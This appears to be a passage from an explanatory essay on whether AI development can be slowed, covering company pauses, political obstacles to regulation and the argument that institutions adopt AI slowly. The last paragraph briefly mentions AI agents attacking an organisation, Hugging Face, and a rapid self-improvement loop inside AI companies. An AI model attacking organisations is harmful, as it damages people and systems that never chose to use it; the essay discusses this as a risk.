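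The companies have already shown some restraint. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", and Anthropic moved the training of its next model from November to January. These decisions contradict the claim that competitors can never hold back. They are much weaker evidence that restraint could last, because both delays were short and nobody outside the companies could enforce them.

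Binding rules face serious political obstacles. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the November proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs whom Stanton interviewed, expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation they pass. Axios reports that about 40% of the American stock market depends on optimism about AI, which gives many people a financial reason to oppose a slowdown. These obstacles consist of votes, investments and decisions that people could change.

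### Institutions and the pace of change

Even if nobody slows the development of AI, it could change society more slowly than its abilities improve. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society but think the pace will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They classify responses to AI by whether people take its potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles to its use seriously. Kapoor and colleagues do both, whereas technological determinists accept the potential but assume that superintelligence will remove the obstacles.

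Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. American factories had electric motors in the 1880s, but most of the productivity gains came in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their buildings and working methods. Hospitals, courts and schools could take just as long to reorganise around AI, and they can refuse some uses of it.

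This argument is weaker where AI needs few institutions to cooperate. An AI company can use a new model in its own research within days, so slow adoption elsewhere would not necessarily slow the self-improvement loop. Harmful uses may not have to wait for adoption either, since AI agents can attack an organisation that has not adopted them, as happened to Hugging Face. Kapoor and colleagues recognise such dangers and recommend several defences, including making AI systems safe. Strengthening society's resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence, would still be useful if attempts to slow AI development failed.
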